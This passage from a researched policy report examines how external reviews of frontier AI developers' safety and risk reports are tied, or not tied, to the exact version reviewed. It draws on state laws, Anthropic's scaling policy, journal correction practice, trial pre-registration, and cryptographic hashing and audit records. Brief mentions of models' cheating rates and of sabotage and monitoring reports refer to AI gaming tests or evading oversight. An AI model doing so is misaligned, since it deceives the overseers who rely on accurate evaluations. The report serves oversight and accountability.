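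Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that breaks these rules, or fails to follow its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Smaller developers of frontier models must also avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but this penalty applies only to large developers.

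### New York and Illinois

New York's amended RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, closely follows the Californian law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The bill text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), matches that law almost word for word on framework changes, outside evaluators, misleading statements and redactions. It is slightly stricter in requiring a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework, but it also leaves "material modification" undefined.

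MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final RAISE Act does not require outside audits, which earlier drafts would have required. Enforcement begins in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Illinois did adopt audits in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The act requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the other two states. The audits start on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*,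 2026). The maximum penalties match New York's, and only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce them (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

A compliance audit is much narrower than METR's reviews. The auditor checks whether a developer met its obligations, and could approve a company whose argument about risk is weak. So an auditor would have reason to check whether reviewers saw the final text if the developer's framework commits to showing it to them, but may have little to audit if the framework doesn't mention revisions.

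The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions rules on retention, auditors' access and the publication of audit results, but not edits that a developer makes after an audit. Financial auditors already have standards for this problem.

Davis Wright Tremaine expects the three similar laws to work as a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their models in all three states. If so, what California left out of its law matters nationwide.

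### Redaction and review in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, covers redactions in section 3.5 and external review of risk reports in section 3.6.

The redaction rules allow several versions of a report. At least 200 employees receive the full text. Other staff with regular clearance receive a version with few redactions, and the public receives one that may have more. Outside reviewers should see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic expects to do this rarely, and says it would not withhold information from reviewers just because it is sensitive. Version 3.4 was the first to require the company to disclose redactions in the public text, though Anthropic says its previous risk report already did so.

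#### When Anthropic must seek a review

Anthropic says it will "work toward" regular outside review and calls the practice an experiment. Its policy requires a full public review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that an outside researcher could not meaningfully judge the conclusion. A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it has come with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

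Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, from April 2026, also lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a whole report or of particular sections. The trust must approve the reviewers and receive regular briefings. This gives someone other than the chief executive a way to start a review, but the review can be private, so the public might never learn about it.

#### Who the reviewers are

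Reviewers need experience of testing for dangerous abilities and should know how such tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also must not have family members, partners or housemates at the company.

Anthropic also wants reviewers with good reasons to be candid. It would avoid, for example, teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, so a group that earns most of its income from AI developers might still qualify. The EU code is stricter about the evaluators it calls independent, who must not depend financially on the developer.

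#### What they receive, and when

Once Anthropic's chief executive and safety officer have approved a report, they share it with the board and the trust. Within a week, the company must send outside reviewers "the same report", and it asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

Of these rules, this one comes closest to keeping the reviewed version unchanged. Reviewers who receive an approved text are less likely to be judging a rough draft, and Anthropic can compare the board's copy with the published report. But no clause prevents Anthropic from editing the report afterwards or requires it to tell the reviewers if it does.

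Anthropic hopes eventually to complete the outside review before the board and the trust consider the report. Both would then have the reviewers' criticism, and the earlier finish would leave Anthropic more time to change the text.

Version 3.4 clarifies that different reviewers can examine different sections, as long as at least one of them sees each section. This makes sense when one section concerns biology and another computer security. But a report could then count as fully reviewed even if no external reviewer had read all of it, and an edit to one section might weaken an argument in another that other reviewers had approved.

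#### What they can publish

Under the policy, Anthropic asks reviewers to judge the report's evidence and reasoning and to assess the redactions, much as METR did in its pilot reviews. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review. If Anthropic kept to this, it could not use the veto it held in METR's pilots. The policy's subjects for review do not include whether the published report matches the one reviewers read.

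#### Changes to reports and to the policy

In each risk report, Anthropic must discuss noteworthy differences between its current safety practices and those in the previous report. If it stopped using a monitor, for example, the next report should mention the change. The rule does not cover mistakes in the previous report, such as the claim that none of the surveyed employees thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

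Anthropic set a higher standard for the policy. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. It has also promised to log every change on its website.

The policy's changelog and Anthropic's website differ on version 3.1. Anthropic had presented its changes to the threshold for automated research as a clarification on the website, but in the changelog it acknowledges "some substantive changes". The changelog also lists a change to how Anthropic uses internal feedback on risk reports, which Anthropic did not describe on the website. Anthropic may have counted this change among its smaller edits, but it would interest anyone studying how risk reports change during review.

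#### What happens if Anthropic breaks its rules

Anthropic's policy contains no fines. Staff can report suspected breaches, anonymously if they wish, and the company promises to investigate. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board, but it "may" decide whether to tell the public. About once a year, it commissions an outside check on whether it followed its main procedures. Like the Illinois audit, this check does not assess whether the company's conclusions were right.

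SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, but Anthropic complies with that law through documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Violating the policy is therefore not necessarily illegal in California, although a misleading public statement about the violation could be.

### Whether any rule identifies the reviewed version

No clause in the EU chapter, in California's or New York's transparency rules, or in Anthropic's policy requires a review statement to identify the exact text or model it covers. LegiScan's summary of the Illinois act mentions no such requirement either. The invented Northfield case shows what this would mean in practice, supposing that each rule applied to its report:

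| Rule | Would anyone learn that "everything" became "most" after the review? |
|---|---|
| EU code | Probably not. The changelog covers updates to a report the company has already approved, and the 3 March text was only a draft. Northfield would not have to attach the institute's review, because the rule on outside reports covers model tests and security reviews. |
| California and New York | Not directly. Northfield would have to summarise the evaluators' involvement, and could face a penalty if its claim of review was materially misleading. |
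| Illinois | Possibly, if the yearly auditor compared the two texts, but perhaps not until months after publication. |
| Anthropic's policy | Only if the institute noticed the change itself. It would then be free to say so in public. |

The EU code does not cover the period before final approval, when reviewers are most likely to be at work. If Northfield had published first and found the gap in its monitoring later, the code would have required a new version with a number, a date and an explanation, at least for the AI Office.

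The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter recommended regular updates, perhaps every two years, which would let the Commission cover that period. Anthropic could act much sooner, since it revised its policy four times between April and July 2026.

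## How scientific publishing records changes after review

Most scientific papers change during review and some are corrected years later, so journals have developed conventions for distinguishing the versions. Several of these conventions would fill gaps in the rules for AI developers. Unlike developers, however, journals divide the work between authors, who write the paper, and an editor, who decides whether to publish it and whether to correct it.

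### One paper and its versions

Suppose some doctors test a sleeping pill on 400 people and submit a paper concluding that it "works in adults of all ages". The editor sends the paper to two expert referees, and one points out that only nine patients were over 70. The doctors change the conclusion to "works in adults under 70", the editor accepts the paper, and the journal publishes it. A year later, a reader notices a wrong dose in a table, and the journal corrects it.

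NISO's *Journal Article Versions (JAV)* (2008) defines the standard names for the versions of a journal article. NISO is an American standards body for publishers and libraries.

| NISO's name | The sleeping-pill paper | Nearest equivalent for a safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Author's original | The doctors' draft before they submit it | A draft the developer has not yet sent to reviewers |
| Submitted manuscript under review | "Adults of all ages" | The draft METR received on 20 August 2025 |
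| Accepted manuscript | "Adults under 70" | None, because no outsider accepts the text |
| Proof | The typeset pages that the doctors check | The final file, with redactions in place |
| Version of record | The published paper | The published report |
| Corrected version of record | The paper with the right dose | The Mythos Preview risk report of 10 April 2026 |
| Enhanced version of record | The paper with an extra data file | A system card with a later appendix |

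Each of these names identifies a stage, which can include several drafts. If the doctors revise the paper twice before the editor accepts it, both revisions are called "submitted manuscript under review". Readers of a review statement that used NISO's names would learn that the reviewers saw an earlier stage, but not which draft they had or how it differed from the published version.

NISO (2024) has proposed a replacement for the 2008 names, partly because so many researchers now post preprints (papers made public before review). According to STM (2024), a trade association for academic publishers, the draft adds semantic versioning, a numbering system from software in which version 1.1 would be a minor revision of 1.0, and 2.0 a major one. In June 2026, NISO's *JAV Revision Working Group* page still listed the draft as under review, so the 2008 names remain current.

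With version numbers, METR could write that it had reviewed version 0.3 of a report that Anthropic published as version 1.0. The numbers would be a less reliable guide to how important a change is. Under NISO's draft, editors decide which changes are minor, and STM supports this. A developer, however, would be judging its own edits, and Anthropic might well have treated the addition of "frontier" to the Opus 4.6 card as minor.

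### The authors' reply to the referees

With each revision, researchers send the editor a reply that quotes every referee comment and explains what they changed and where, or why they disagree. Many journals also ask for a copy of the manuscript with the edits marked. Journals used to keep all this private, but a growing number publish the referees' reports and the replies with the paper. Nature has done so automatically for research papers submitted since June 2025.

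A published reply from Anthropic would have explained what happened to the issues that disappeared from METR's review of the 2025 pilot report. OpenAI's list of recommendations for gpt-oss is similar to such a reply but incomplete.

But authors only have to answer the comments they receive. Northfield's own engineer found the gap in its monitoring, so Northfield could have answered everything the institute asked without mentioning the gap. The copy with marked edits would have shown the change from "everything" to "most", provided Northfield made the edit before sending that copy.

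### Acceptance and publication

NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024) describes an accepted manuscript as one for which "a second party (the publisher) takes permanent responsibility". The referees may not have read the final text, because an editor can approve changes that look simple without sending the paper back to them. Journal papers can therefore also change between review and publication, but someone other than the authors has usually looked at the changes. Nobody had that role at Northfield. METR could criticise Anthropic's reports but could not make Anthropic revise them before publication.

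NISO defines the version of record as "fixed" and excludes early releases that still need copy-editing or typesetting. The journal gives it a DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to the paper even if the journal's website moves. A DOI would have helped readers find Anthropic's corrected risk report for Mythos Preview, which appeared at a new web address, but it would not have given them any information about the drafts.

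Journals sometimes replace files after declaring a version of record. *Article Versions Notes* (2025), a log for one paper in Current Oncology, records that the journal uploaded the PDF as the version of record at 9:33 a.m. on 1 April and an updated file in another format at 9:46. The entries give no reason, so a reader can't tell whether the journal fixed a broken link or altered a result. Anthropic's system card changelogs are less precise about time but usually much more useful.

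### Correcting the published paper

When a reader reports a wrong dose in a published article, the editor has to choose a kind of notice. Many editors follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body for editors and publishers. COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) reserve retraction for articles so flawed that readers cannot rely on their findings. Kristin Inman's unofficial summary in Science Editor, *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, describes the other options. A small error needs only a correction if it leaves the conclusions intact and involves no misconduct. If there are serious concerns but the evidence is inconclusive, the editor can publish an expression of concern, which warns readers while the investigation continues.

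By these criteria, Anthropic's missing survey answer called for a correction, because the facts were clear and METR still accepted the conclusion. An expression of concern would have suited the flawed experiments on suspicious side tasks in the February 2026 sabotage report.

COPE also published guidance on expressions of concern in 2025. It recommends issuing one if resolving a credible problem will take "some time (eg several months)", according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. For retractions, COPE asks only that editors publish the notice as soon as possible. Andrew Grey, a researcher who has exposed many unreliable papers, told Retraction Watch that this was too vague and that a few weeks should be enough. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, replied that the time needed to reach a decision varies too much for a fixed limit.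 Grey was asking about the delay after the decision, for which a limit seems easier to set. METR's wait for Anthropic's updates has the same weakness, because it also has no deadline.

Under COPE's guidance, the editor makes the final decision on a retraction unless the editor has a conflict of interest. A developer deciding whether to retract its own safety report would always have one.

#### What a correction should contain

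The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) has more detailed rules for ordinary corrections. Under its *Corrections and Version Control*, journals should at least publish a notice that details the changes and cites the original, and post a new version of the article with the changes and their dates. They should also archive earlier versions and mark them prominently as out of date.

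The committee follows much the same rule itself. The archived January 2026 edition of ICMJE's *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2026) has annotations marking what changed in that edition and a stamp directing readers to the current one. Anthropic's superseded system cards have no such stamp.

#### The Crossmark button

Crossmark is another solution to the problem of old copies. It is a button that publishers place on an article, and readers can click it to see whether the article has been corrected, retracted or otherwise updated. Crossref, a nonprofit that registers DOIs for publishers, runs the service. To record an update, the publisher chooses from 12 types, including "clarification", "correction" and "new version", and must supply the DOI of the article it is updating.

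Crossref discourages publishers from changing an article under its existing DOI, which it calls an "in-situ update", because readers then cannot tell their downloaded copy from the new version. It prefers a separate notice with its own DOI. If the first Claude 4 card had carried a button linking to such notices, someone who had saved the file in May 2025 could have learned in September that Anthropic had corrected the cheating rates.

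The Crossmark button shows an update only if the publisher has registered it, so it won't reveal silent edits. Crossref's advice covers only "significant updates", so someone has to decide which updates are significant. Crossmark would not have shown Northfield's edit, because it tracks changes to published articles and Northfield changed its report before publishing it.

#### Sending a correction back to the reviewers

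Journals rarely ask referees to examine a correction, but they can. *Retraction and republication* (Cagney, Horton and colleagues, 2016) describes a paper in which a miscalculation affected almost every number. Most of the differences may have been small; the share of patients who had received aspirin within a day of reaching hospital in 2001, for instance, rose from 79.3% to 79.7%. The error came to light eight days before the deadline for the printed issue. The journal postponed printing and sent the corrected data to two clinical and two statistical reviewers, who agreed that the corrections were appropriate and the conclusions unchanged.

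The article's title refers to retracting a paper and replacing it with a corrected version. Doing the same with a safety report would let a developer withdraw a flawed version without leaving the model undocumented. The repeated review is just as useful, because the reviewers as well as the authors said that the conclusions still held. METR's updated review of Anthropic's sabotage report served a similar purpose, but the public never received the corrected text.

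### When journals skip the notice

In March 2024 René Aquarius, a researcher in the Netherlands, noticed overlapping patterns in a figure from a 2016 paper about the blood-brain barrier. He raised this on PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss published papers, and one of the paper's authors promised to check the original data. A month later the journal had replaced the figure without publishing a notice. He complained again, and the journal published a correction in July, according to Retraction Watch's "Stealth corrections" (2024).

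In *The existence of stealth corrections in scientific literature*, Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues (2024) define a stealth correction as a change to a published article without a note or other sign of the change. They collected examples from their own work, from the social media accounts of people who look for errors in papers, and from searches of PubPeer for phrases such as "no erratum". They found 131 affected articles. In 92 of them, the journal had changed content such as figures, data or text, according to Physics World's *Seen a paper changed without notification*. The rest had changes to details such as authors' names, ethics statements and editorial dates.

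After the researchers drew attention to the cases, five of the papers received official correction notices and nine received expressions of concern. Journals restored the original version of 17 and retracted 11.

These numbers don't measure how common stealth corrections are, because a case is counted only if somebody noticed a difference between two copies. More than half of the papers (76 of 131) also came from one cancer journal. A 2026 update by Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, *Stealth corrections are still a threat to scientific integrity*, added 32 cases but again described them as chance findings.

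The new cases help explain why a publisher might avoid a notice. In 16 of them, the publisher MDPI had moved papers out of special issues that the papers' own authors had helped edit. A major directory of journals can remove a journal if such papers make up too large a share of a special issue, so the moves helped MDPI stay within the limit. MDPI says the moves did not affect the scientific record and needed no notice. The papers' text may not have changed, but readers could no longer see that an author had also edited the original issue.

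In three other cases, MDPI replaced a referee's name with "anonymous" on review reports it had already published. It cited European privacy law, but made the change only after others had linked the referee to a "review mill", a group suspected of producing peer reviews in bulk, and the referee claimed not to have written the report. For a safety report, the equivalent would be removing a reviewer's name from the review statement after someone questioned the review, and a changelog that covered only the body of the report would not record that change.

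Elsevier told Retraction Watch in 2024 that it did not correct articles without a formal notice. The update lists three more Elsevier papers in which somebody had silently replaced an image. Elsevier retracted all three, but only 4 to 12 months after readers noticed the change.

Journals have also quietly deleted phrases that authors had evidently copied from a chatbot's answer, which removes the evidence of how they wrote the paper. Glynn (2024) argues in *Academ-AI* that undeclared AI use discovered after publication requires a formal correction.

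#### Whether trivial changes need a notice

Aquarius and colleagues want publishers to log every change publicly, however small. Julia Rohrer, a psychologist who was not involved in the study, is less strict. She once had a journal add her missing middle initial without a notice, which she thinks is fine because readers have limited attention. She still wants a complete version history and clear rules about which changes to point out.

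The two positions are compatible if the log and the notices are separate. A log of every edit would have recorded the change to Northfield's sentence even if Northfield thought it trivial, and a notice would have alerted people who never read logs. But Tom Heyman, who has studied corrections in psychology journals, warned that journals sometimes describe a change as minor when it may affect the conclusions. He suggested that asking referees to assess corrections would make it harder to mislabel changes in this way.

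### Reviews attached to numbered versions

Two publishers tie each review to a specific version of the paper. One of them, F1000Research, publishes a paper after basic checks and only then invites named referees, so the text they read is already public. Each referee approves the paper, approves it with reservations or does not approve it, and the report stays with the version reviewed. A revised version has its own number and DOI and begins with a summary of the changes. The review status also appears in citations. For example, COPE's reading list cites a 2017 article on amending published papers as "version 1; peer review: 2 approved with reservations".

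When nobody has reviewed the newest version of an article, F1000Research carries forward the referees' most recent verdicts. The title may therefore contain "version 2; peer review: 2 approved" even though both referees read only version 1. A grid beside the article shows which version each referee read, with their places in the row for version 2 left empty, but the citation does not include this information.

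eLife, a biology journal, stopped accepting or rejecting papers after review in 2023. Its editors choose preprints to review and publish them with the referees' comments and a short assessment, which uses standard terms such as "important" for the findings and "incomplete" for the evidence. The authors can revise the paper, and eLife publishes the result as a new version, with a fresh assessment if the reviewers have changed their minds. The authors, not the editors, decide when to declare a version of record.

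If authors publish a revised version through eLife without another round of review, the earlier assessment stays with the paper, and readers have to compare dates to see which version it covered. If the authors instead post a newer draft on a preprint server without sending it to eLife, eLife's page keeps showing the version the referees read.

If Northfield's report had included a grid like the one at F1000Research, the row for 3 March would have linked to the institute's review and the row for 20 March would have been empty. That would have been enough to correct the impression left by the sentence "This report was externally reviewed".

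F1000Research makes every reviewed version public, which is a drawback. Under this policy, Northfield would have had to publish a false statement about its monitor, and real drafts may contain information that helps attackers. A developer could publish the grid and keep the draft private, but readers would learn only that the texts differed. The grid also wouldn't have helped readers of METR's updated reviews of Anthropic's work, because neither review covered a published version.

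### Registered Reports

In the formats described so far, reviewers read a paper after the authors know their results. By then the authors may have changed what they were looking for, and the finished paper may not show this. Registered Reports, which the journal Cortex introduced in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer, move the main review to before the results are known.

The authors submit their question, methods and planned analysis before collecting the data, when referees can still improve the experiment. If the editor approves the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the authors follow the plan and meet agreed quality standards. The authors register the approved plan in a repository that records the date, sometimes keeping it private until the paper is ready.

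After the experiment, the authors submit the same introduction and methods with the results added. The referees, often the same people who reviewed the plan, compare the paper with it. The authors must disclose and explain every departure from the plan, and should consult the editor before making an important one. They can include analyses they think of later under a separate heading for exploratory work.

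In OpenAI's review for gpt-oss, the reviewers also commented on the method before OpenAI ran the final experiments. But OpenAI did not publish a fixed plan, and the reviewers had no formal second stage in which to check whether it had followed one.

The format would have been especially useful for Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6. With a registered plan, Anthropic would have had to declare its decision to follow up only the five more worrying answers as a departure from the plan, or defend it to the referees before anybody answered. Even with the plan, the referees would still have needed the employees' actual replies to find the missing answer.

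Registered Reports are less suitable for discovering unexpected behaviour, which is an important part of safety testing. They also take time, and a developer may be unwilling to promise that it will publish a dangerous result. The developer could keep the plan secret and use a cryptographic timestamp to prove that it existed by a given date, but outsiders couldn't compare the plan with the report until the developer released the plan.

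### Checking trials against their plans

Medical researchers have to register the plans of most clinical trials in public databases, but journals do not always make the published papers follow those plans. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) tested what happened when outsiders pointed out the differences.

A trial's outcomes are the things researchers measure to decide whether a treatment works. Suppose doctors testing a sleeping pill planned to measure hours of sleep, found no improvement, and reported how rested people felt instead. If they measured enough things, one would probably show an improvement by chance. Researchers may have sound reasons to change an outcome, but CONSORT, a widely used set of guidelines for reporting trials, requires them to disclose and explain the change.

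Goldacre and colleagues examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. They compared each paper with a plan dated before the trial began. This plan was the protocol or, if no protocol from before the trial was public, the registry entry. A second researcher checked each comparison, and a senior academic then repeated it. The team counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper disclosed the change.

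The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary (main) outcomes and 55% of the secondary outcomes. They also contained an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes each. The team found discrepancies in 58 trials and sent the journals a letter about each trial.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5, all online and some in print |
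| BMJ | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2, online |
| JAMA | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| The Lancet | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16, after 150 days on average |
| New England Journal of Medicine | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

Only two formal corrections followed. The BMJ corrected one trial report, and Annals corrected a statement that a protocol was available on request, after the drug company Gilead had refused to supply it.

The journals gave several reasons for resisting. CONSORT listed the New England Journal of Medicine as a supporter, but the journal answered that it had never required authors to comply. It also argued that any interested reader could compare the paper with the registered plan. That comparison took Goldacre's team one to seven hours per trial. JAMA blamed inaccurate registry entries on the people running the registries, and complained that the letters were repetitive and lacked detail. The team added detail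 to its later letters, but JAMA published none of them.

Annals had a more serious objection, that plans can be wrong and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". That is a good argument for allowing changes, but CONSORT already allows them. Annals also accused Goldacre and colleagues of looking for exact word matches, which they denied. They had published their assessment of every outcome, so outsiders could check the dispute. Feedback on this material revealed two mistakes among 756 reported discrepancies.

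The study covered six weeks at five prominent journals, so it does not show how other journals behave. The editors may also have treated the letters differently because they came from an organised campaign. But the study shows that a public, dated plan is not enough to get a paper corrected, even at journals that have promised to follow the rules.

For AI safety tests, the plan is often missing as well. OpenAI did not share its pre-registered thresholds for biology and chemistry, so an outside team could not make the comparison that COMPare made. If OpenAI had published the thresholds before testing, anyone could have checked whether it later applied the same thresholds, but not whether they were strict enough.

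Goldacre and colleagues also departed from their original protocol by adding two outcomes at the end of the study. They disclosed and explained the change in two sentences.

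## How software ties a check to an exact version

Goldacre's team had to compare each trial with its plan by hand. A computer can tell almost instantly whether two files are identical, and programmers use this to record which version somebody checked. Companies that audit financial software routinely keep such records, and in at least one case outsiders could show that money was lost through code the auditor had not read.

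### How a hash identifies a file

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, one of the most common, cuts the file into blocks of 64 bytes and mixes them one by one into a running value. The value left after the last block is the file's hash, which programmers usually write as 64 letters and digits. Every block affects the final value, so changing a single character produces a completely different hash.

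Suppose a report consists of one sentence that typists use for practice, and the developer changes the last word after the review:

| Copy | Text | SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | d7a8fbb307d7809469ca9abcb0082e4f8d5651e46d3cdb762d02d0bf37c9e592 |
| Published | The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy cog | e4c4d8f3bf76b692de791a173e05321150f7a345b46484fe427f6acc7ecc81be |

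The reviewers could write, "We reviewed the file with the SHA-256 hash d7a8fbb3…37c9e592", preferably giving all 64 characters. A reader can then use a free program to compute the hash of any copy of the report. If the hashes match, the reader has the reviewed version, and doesn't need to trust the developer or see the reviewers' copy to confirm it. Here the published copy's hash would not match.

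Some files must share a hash, because there are more possible files than hashes, but nobody has publicly produced such a pair for SHA-256. In 2017 researchers made two different PDFs with the same hash under SHA-1, an older and weaker function. A dishonest developer could use that technique to prepare two reports, send one to the reviewers and publish the other.

A hash can't show how much a file has changed, and exporting the same text to PDF again can produce a different hash, so the parties have to keep the exact file. A report can't contain its own hash, because adding the hash would change the file, so a review statement that identifies the published report by its hash has to be a separate document.

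### How Git links one version to the next

Most programmers keep track of their work with Git, a program that saves each version of a project as a "commit". Git identifies a commit in three steps:

1. It computes a hash for the contents of each file. In an example from Git's documentation, the text "test content" gets a hash beginning d670460b.
2. It lists the names and hashes of the files in each folder and hashes the list. A folder inside another folder appears in the outer folder's list.
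3. It combines the hash of the top folder with the author, the date, a short message and the hash of the previous commit, and hashes the result.

Adding one space to one file changes the hash of the file, the folders that contain it and the commit, as thoughtram's *the anatomy of a git commit* (2014) shows. Changing an old commit also changes the hash of every commit after it. So a reviewer who names one commit identifies every file in the project and its recorded history up to that commit.

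Commit hashes are hard to remember, so programmers give important commits readable names, called tags, such as "Ver-1.0-Alpha" in O'Reilly's *Basic Git Concepts*. An ordinary tag is a weak record of a review, because the project's owner can move it to a different commit. A signed tag also carries a digital signature, which the signer makes with a secret key and anyone can check with the matching public key. If the institute in the Northfield example had signed a tag on the draft of 3 March, Northfield could not have put the institute's signature on the edited version.

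Git is much less reliable about dates. A commit's date comes from its author's computer, and the author can set it to anything. The repository's owner can also rewrite the entire history, and only people who kept the old hashes would notice.

### Signed statements about a file

A signed tag is a simple attestation. In-toto, an open framework for securing software, gives attestations a standard form with two main parts. The "subject" identifies one or more files by their hashes, and the "predicate" contains a claim about them. The signature covers both, so moving the claim to another file invalidates the signature.

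SLSA, a set of security standards for building software, uses this form to record where a program came from. A GitHub user, ralphbean, in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, points out that several statements about an AI model could use it too. The first three rows of this table come from that list, and the last shows how an outside review could use the same form:

| Statement | Who would normally sign | What the signer claims |
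|---|---|---|
| Model signature | The publisher | These are the files we published |
| SLSA provenance | The system that built the files | We made these files from this source, in this way |
| Bill of materials | The publisher | The model depends on these components and datasets |
| External review | The reviewers | We examined this file, on these dates, with this access and this result |

Attestations like these are already common for ordinary software. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* lists Homebrew, PyPI and Maven Central, from which programmers download a great deal of free software, among the services that adopted them in 2024 and early 2025. (Sigstore is an open-source project that makes signing tools.)

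The signature proves who made the claim, provided the signer has kept the key secret, but it doesn't prove that the claim is true. Northfield could sign "This report was externally reviewed" and attach it to the hash of its published report, and the signature would be valid even if no one had reviewed it. The institute's own signature would be much stronger evidence of a review.

### How a public log exposes deletions and false dates

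Suppose the institute signs a critical statement in March and later regrets it. It could delete the statement from its website, or sign a more favourable one in May and backdate it to 10 March, and both statements would have genuine signatures.

A transparency log, a public list to which people can add entries but from which nobody should be able to remove them, makes this harder. Sigstore's *Rekor* describes one for signed information about software. The log's operator hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one hash, called the root, remains. With four entries, A to D, the operator combines the hashes of A and B, combines those of C and D, and then combines the two results to get the root.

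To prove that C is in the log, the operator sends a reader the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The reader combines these with the hash of C to recompute the root, then compares it with the published one. The check stays quick for long logs, because a log of a million entries requires only about 20 hashes from the operator.

If the operator deletes B, the root changes. Anyone who saved the earlier root can ask for proof that the current log is the old one with new entries added at the end, and the operator won't be able to provide it. The operator might still show different logs to different people. To prevent this, outside "witnesses" can check each new root against the last one they saw, then sign the new one. Sigstore's *Rekor v2* announces that the new version has this check built in.

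The backdated statement would also stand out, because the institute could only add it after entries from April. For a more exact date, the institute would need a timestamp from an independent service. The first version of Rekor signed timestamps itself, but users of the second have to get them elsewhere, as Sigstore explained to developers. A timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain time, but the file may be older.

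Certificate Transparency applied this design to websites before Sigstore adopted it for software. Browsers use certificates to check that they have reached the real site, so a certificate issued to an impostor is dangerous. Site owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested. The system works largely because major browsers reject certificates that lack evidence of logging.

Safety reports have no equivalent of the browser. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* says the log's purpose is to ensure "that a signature cannot be produced and then hidden", but this works only if people refuse signatures that are not in the log. If nobody expects safety reports to be logged, a developer can publish the edited report without logging it.

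### Audits that name a commit

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a shared public record kept by many computers. Many smart contracts hold large sums of money and accept instructions from anyone, so a single serious mistake in the code can be enough for an attacker to exploit. Developers often pay specialist firms to audit the code first, and the firms usually identify the commit they examined.

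OpenZeppelin's report (November 2025) names one commit for each of the two projects it audited, then lists the files it covered. It found 39 issues, of which the client fully resolved 32 and partly resolved 3. Nethermind's *NM-0758 Mellow-SyncDepositQueue* (2025) has separate fields for the initial and final commits. Both contain the same hash, and the report records no issues that the client had to fix. If the client had changed the code during the audit, the summary page would have shown two different hashes.

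ConsenSys Diligence's *Connext NXTP* (2021) is especially useful as a model for AI reviews, because the code kept changing. Connext was developing a system for moving money between blockchains, and the audit had three stages:

| Date in 2021 | Version | What the auditors did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 July to 6 August | Commit 494d07d3 | Three auditors spent 25 person-days on the code |
| 30 August to 3 September | Commit 0656436d | One of them checked the revised contracts and updated the report |
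| November | Later versions | Nothing; Connext claimed further fixes and asked for publication |

In the second stage, the auditor confirmed that Connext had fixed the critical problem and one major problem in its contracts, but found that the revision had introduced another major one. Connext had put a check on the size of a fee in code that ran on both blockchains, although the check belonged only on the receiving one. This could have blocked a legitimate payment and cost one of the parties its money. The Connext audit is a good reason to allow more than the one day METR spent on Anthropic's revised sabotage report.

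By November, Connext said it had fixed this problem too. ConsenSys Diligence labelled it "Unverified Fix", named the commit that supposedly contained the fix and said it had not reviewed that commit or anything else after 0656436d. It also marked one passage in the report that applied only to the original code and another that it had expanded since the first version. Readers can therefore tell what the auditors checked, what they knew only from the client and how the report had changed.

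### Nomad: a flaw that arrived after the audit began

In August 2022, attackers emptied Nomad, a bridge between blockchains. A bridge locks a customer's money on one blockchain and creates an equivalent token on another. An attacker who can make it register a deposit that never happened can take other customers' money.

The most detailed official account is *In the Matter of Illusory Systems, Inc*, a complaint in which the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accuses the company behind Nomad of poor security. The FTC alleges that in June 2022 Nomad introduced new code "in response to a security audit" without testing it adequately, and that this code contained the flaw. Nomad released the update on 21 June. Attackers discovered the flaw on 1 August, others copied their method, and together they took about $186 million within hours. Nomad recovered some of it, but customers lost more than $100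 million.

Before acting on a message, the bridge checked whether the message belonged to a batch it had accepted as valid. Each batch had an identifying value, and a message that nobody had proved valid got the default value of zero. According to Veridise's *Bridge misconfiguration vulnerability*, the June update led the bridge to treat zero as an accepted batch, so it treated every unproved message as valid. The FTC alleges that Nomad mostly tested whether valid messages got through and did not test whether the bridge would accept certain invalid ones.

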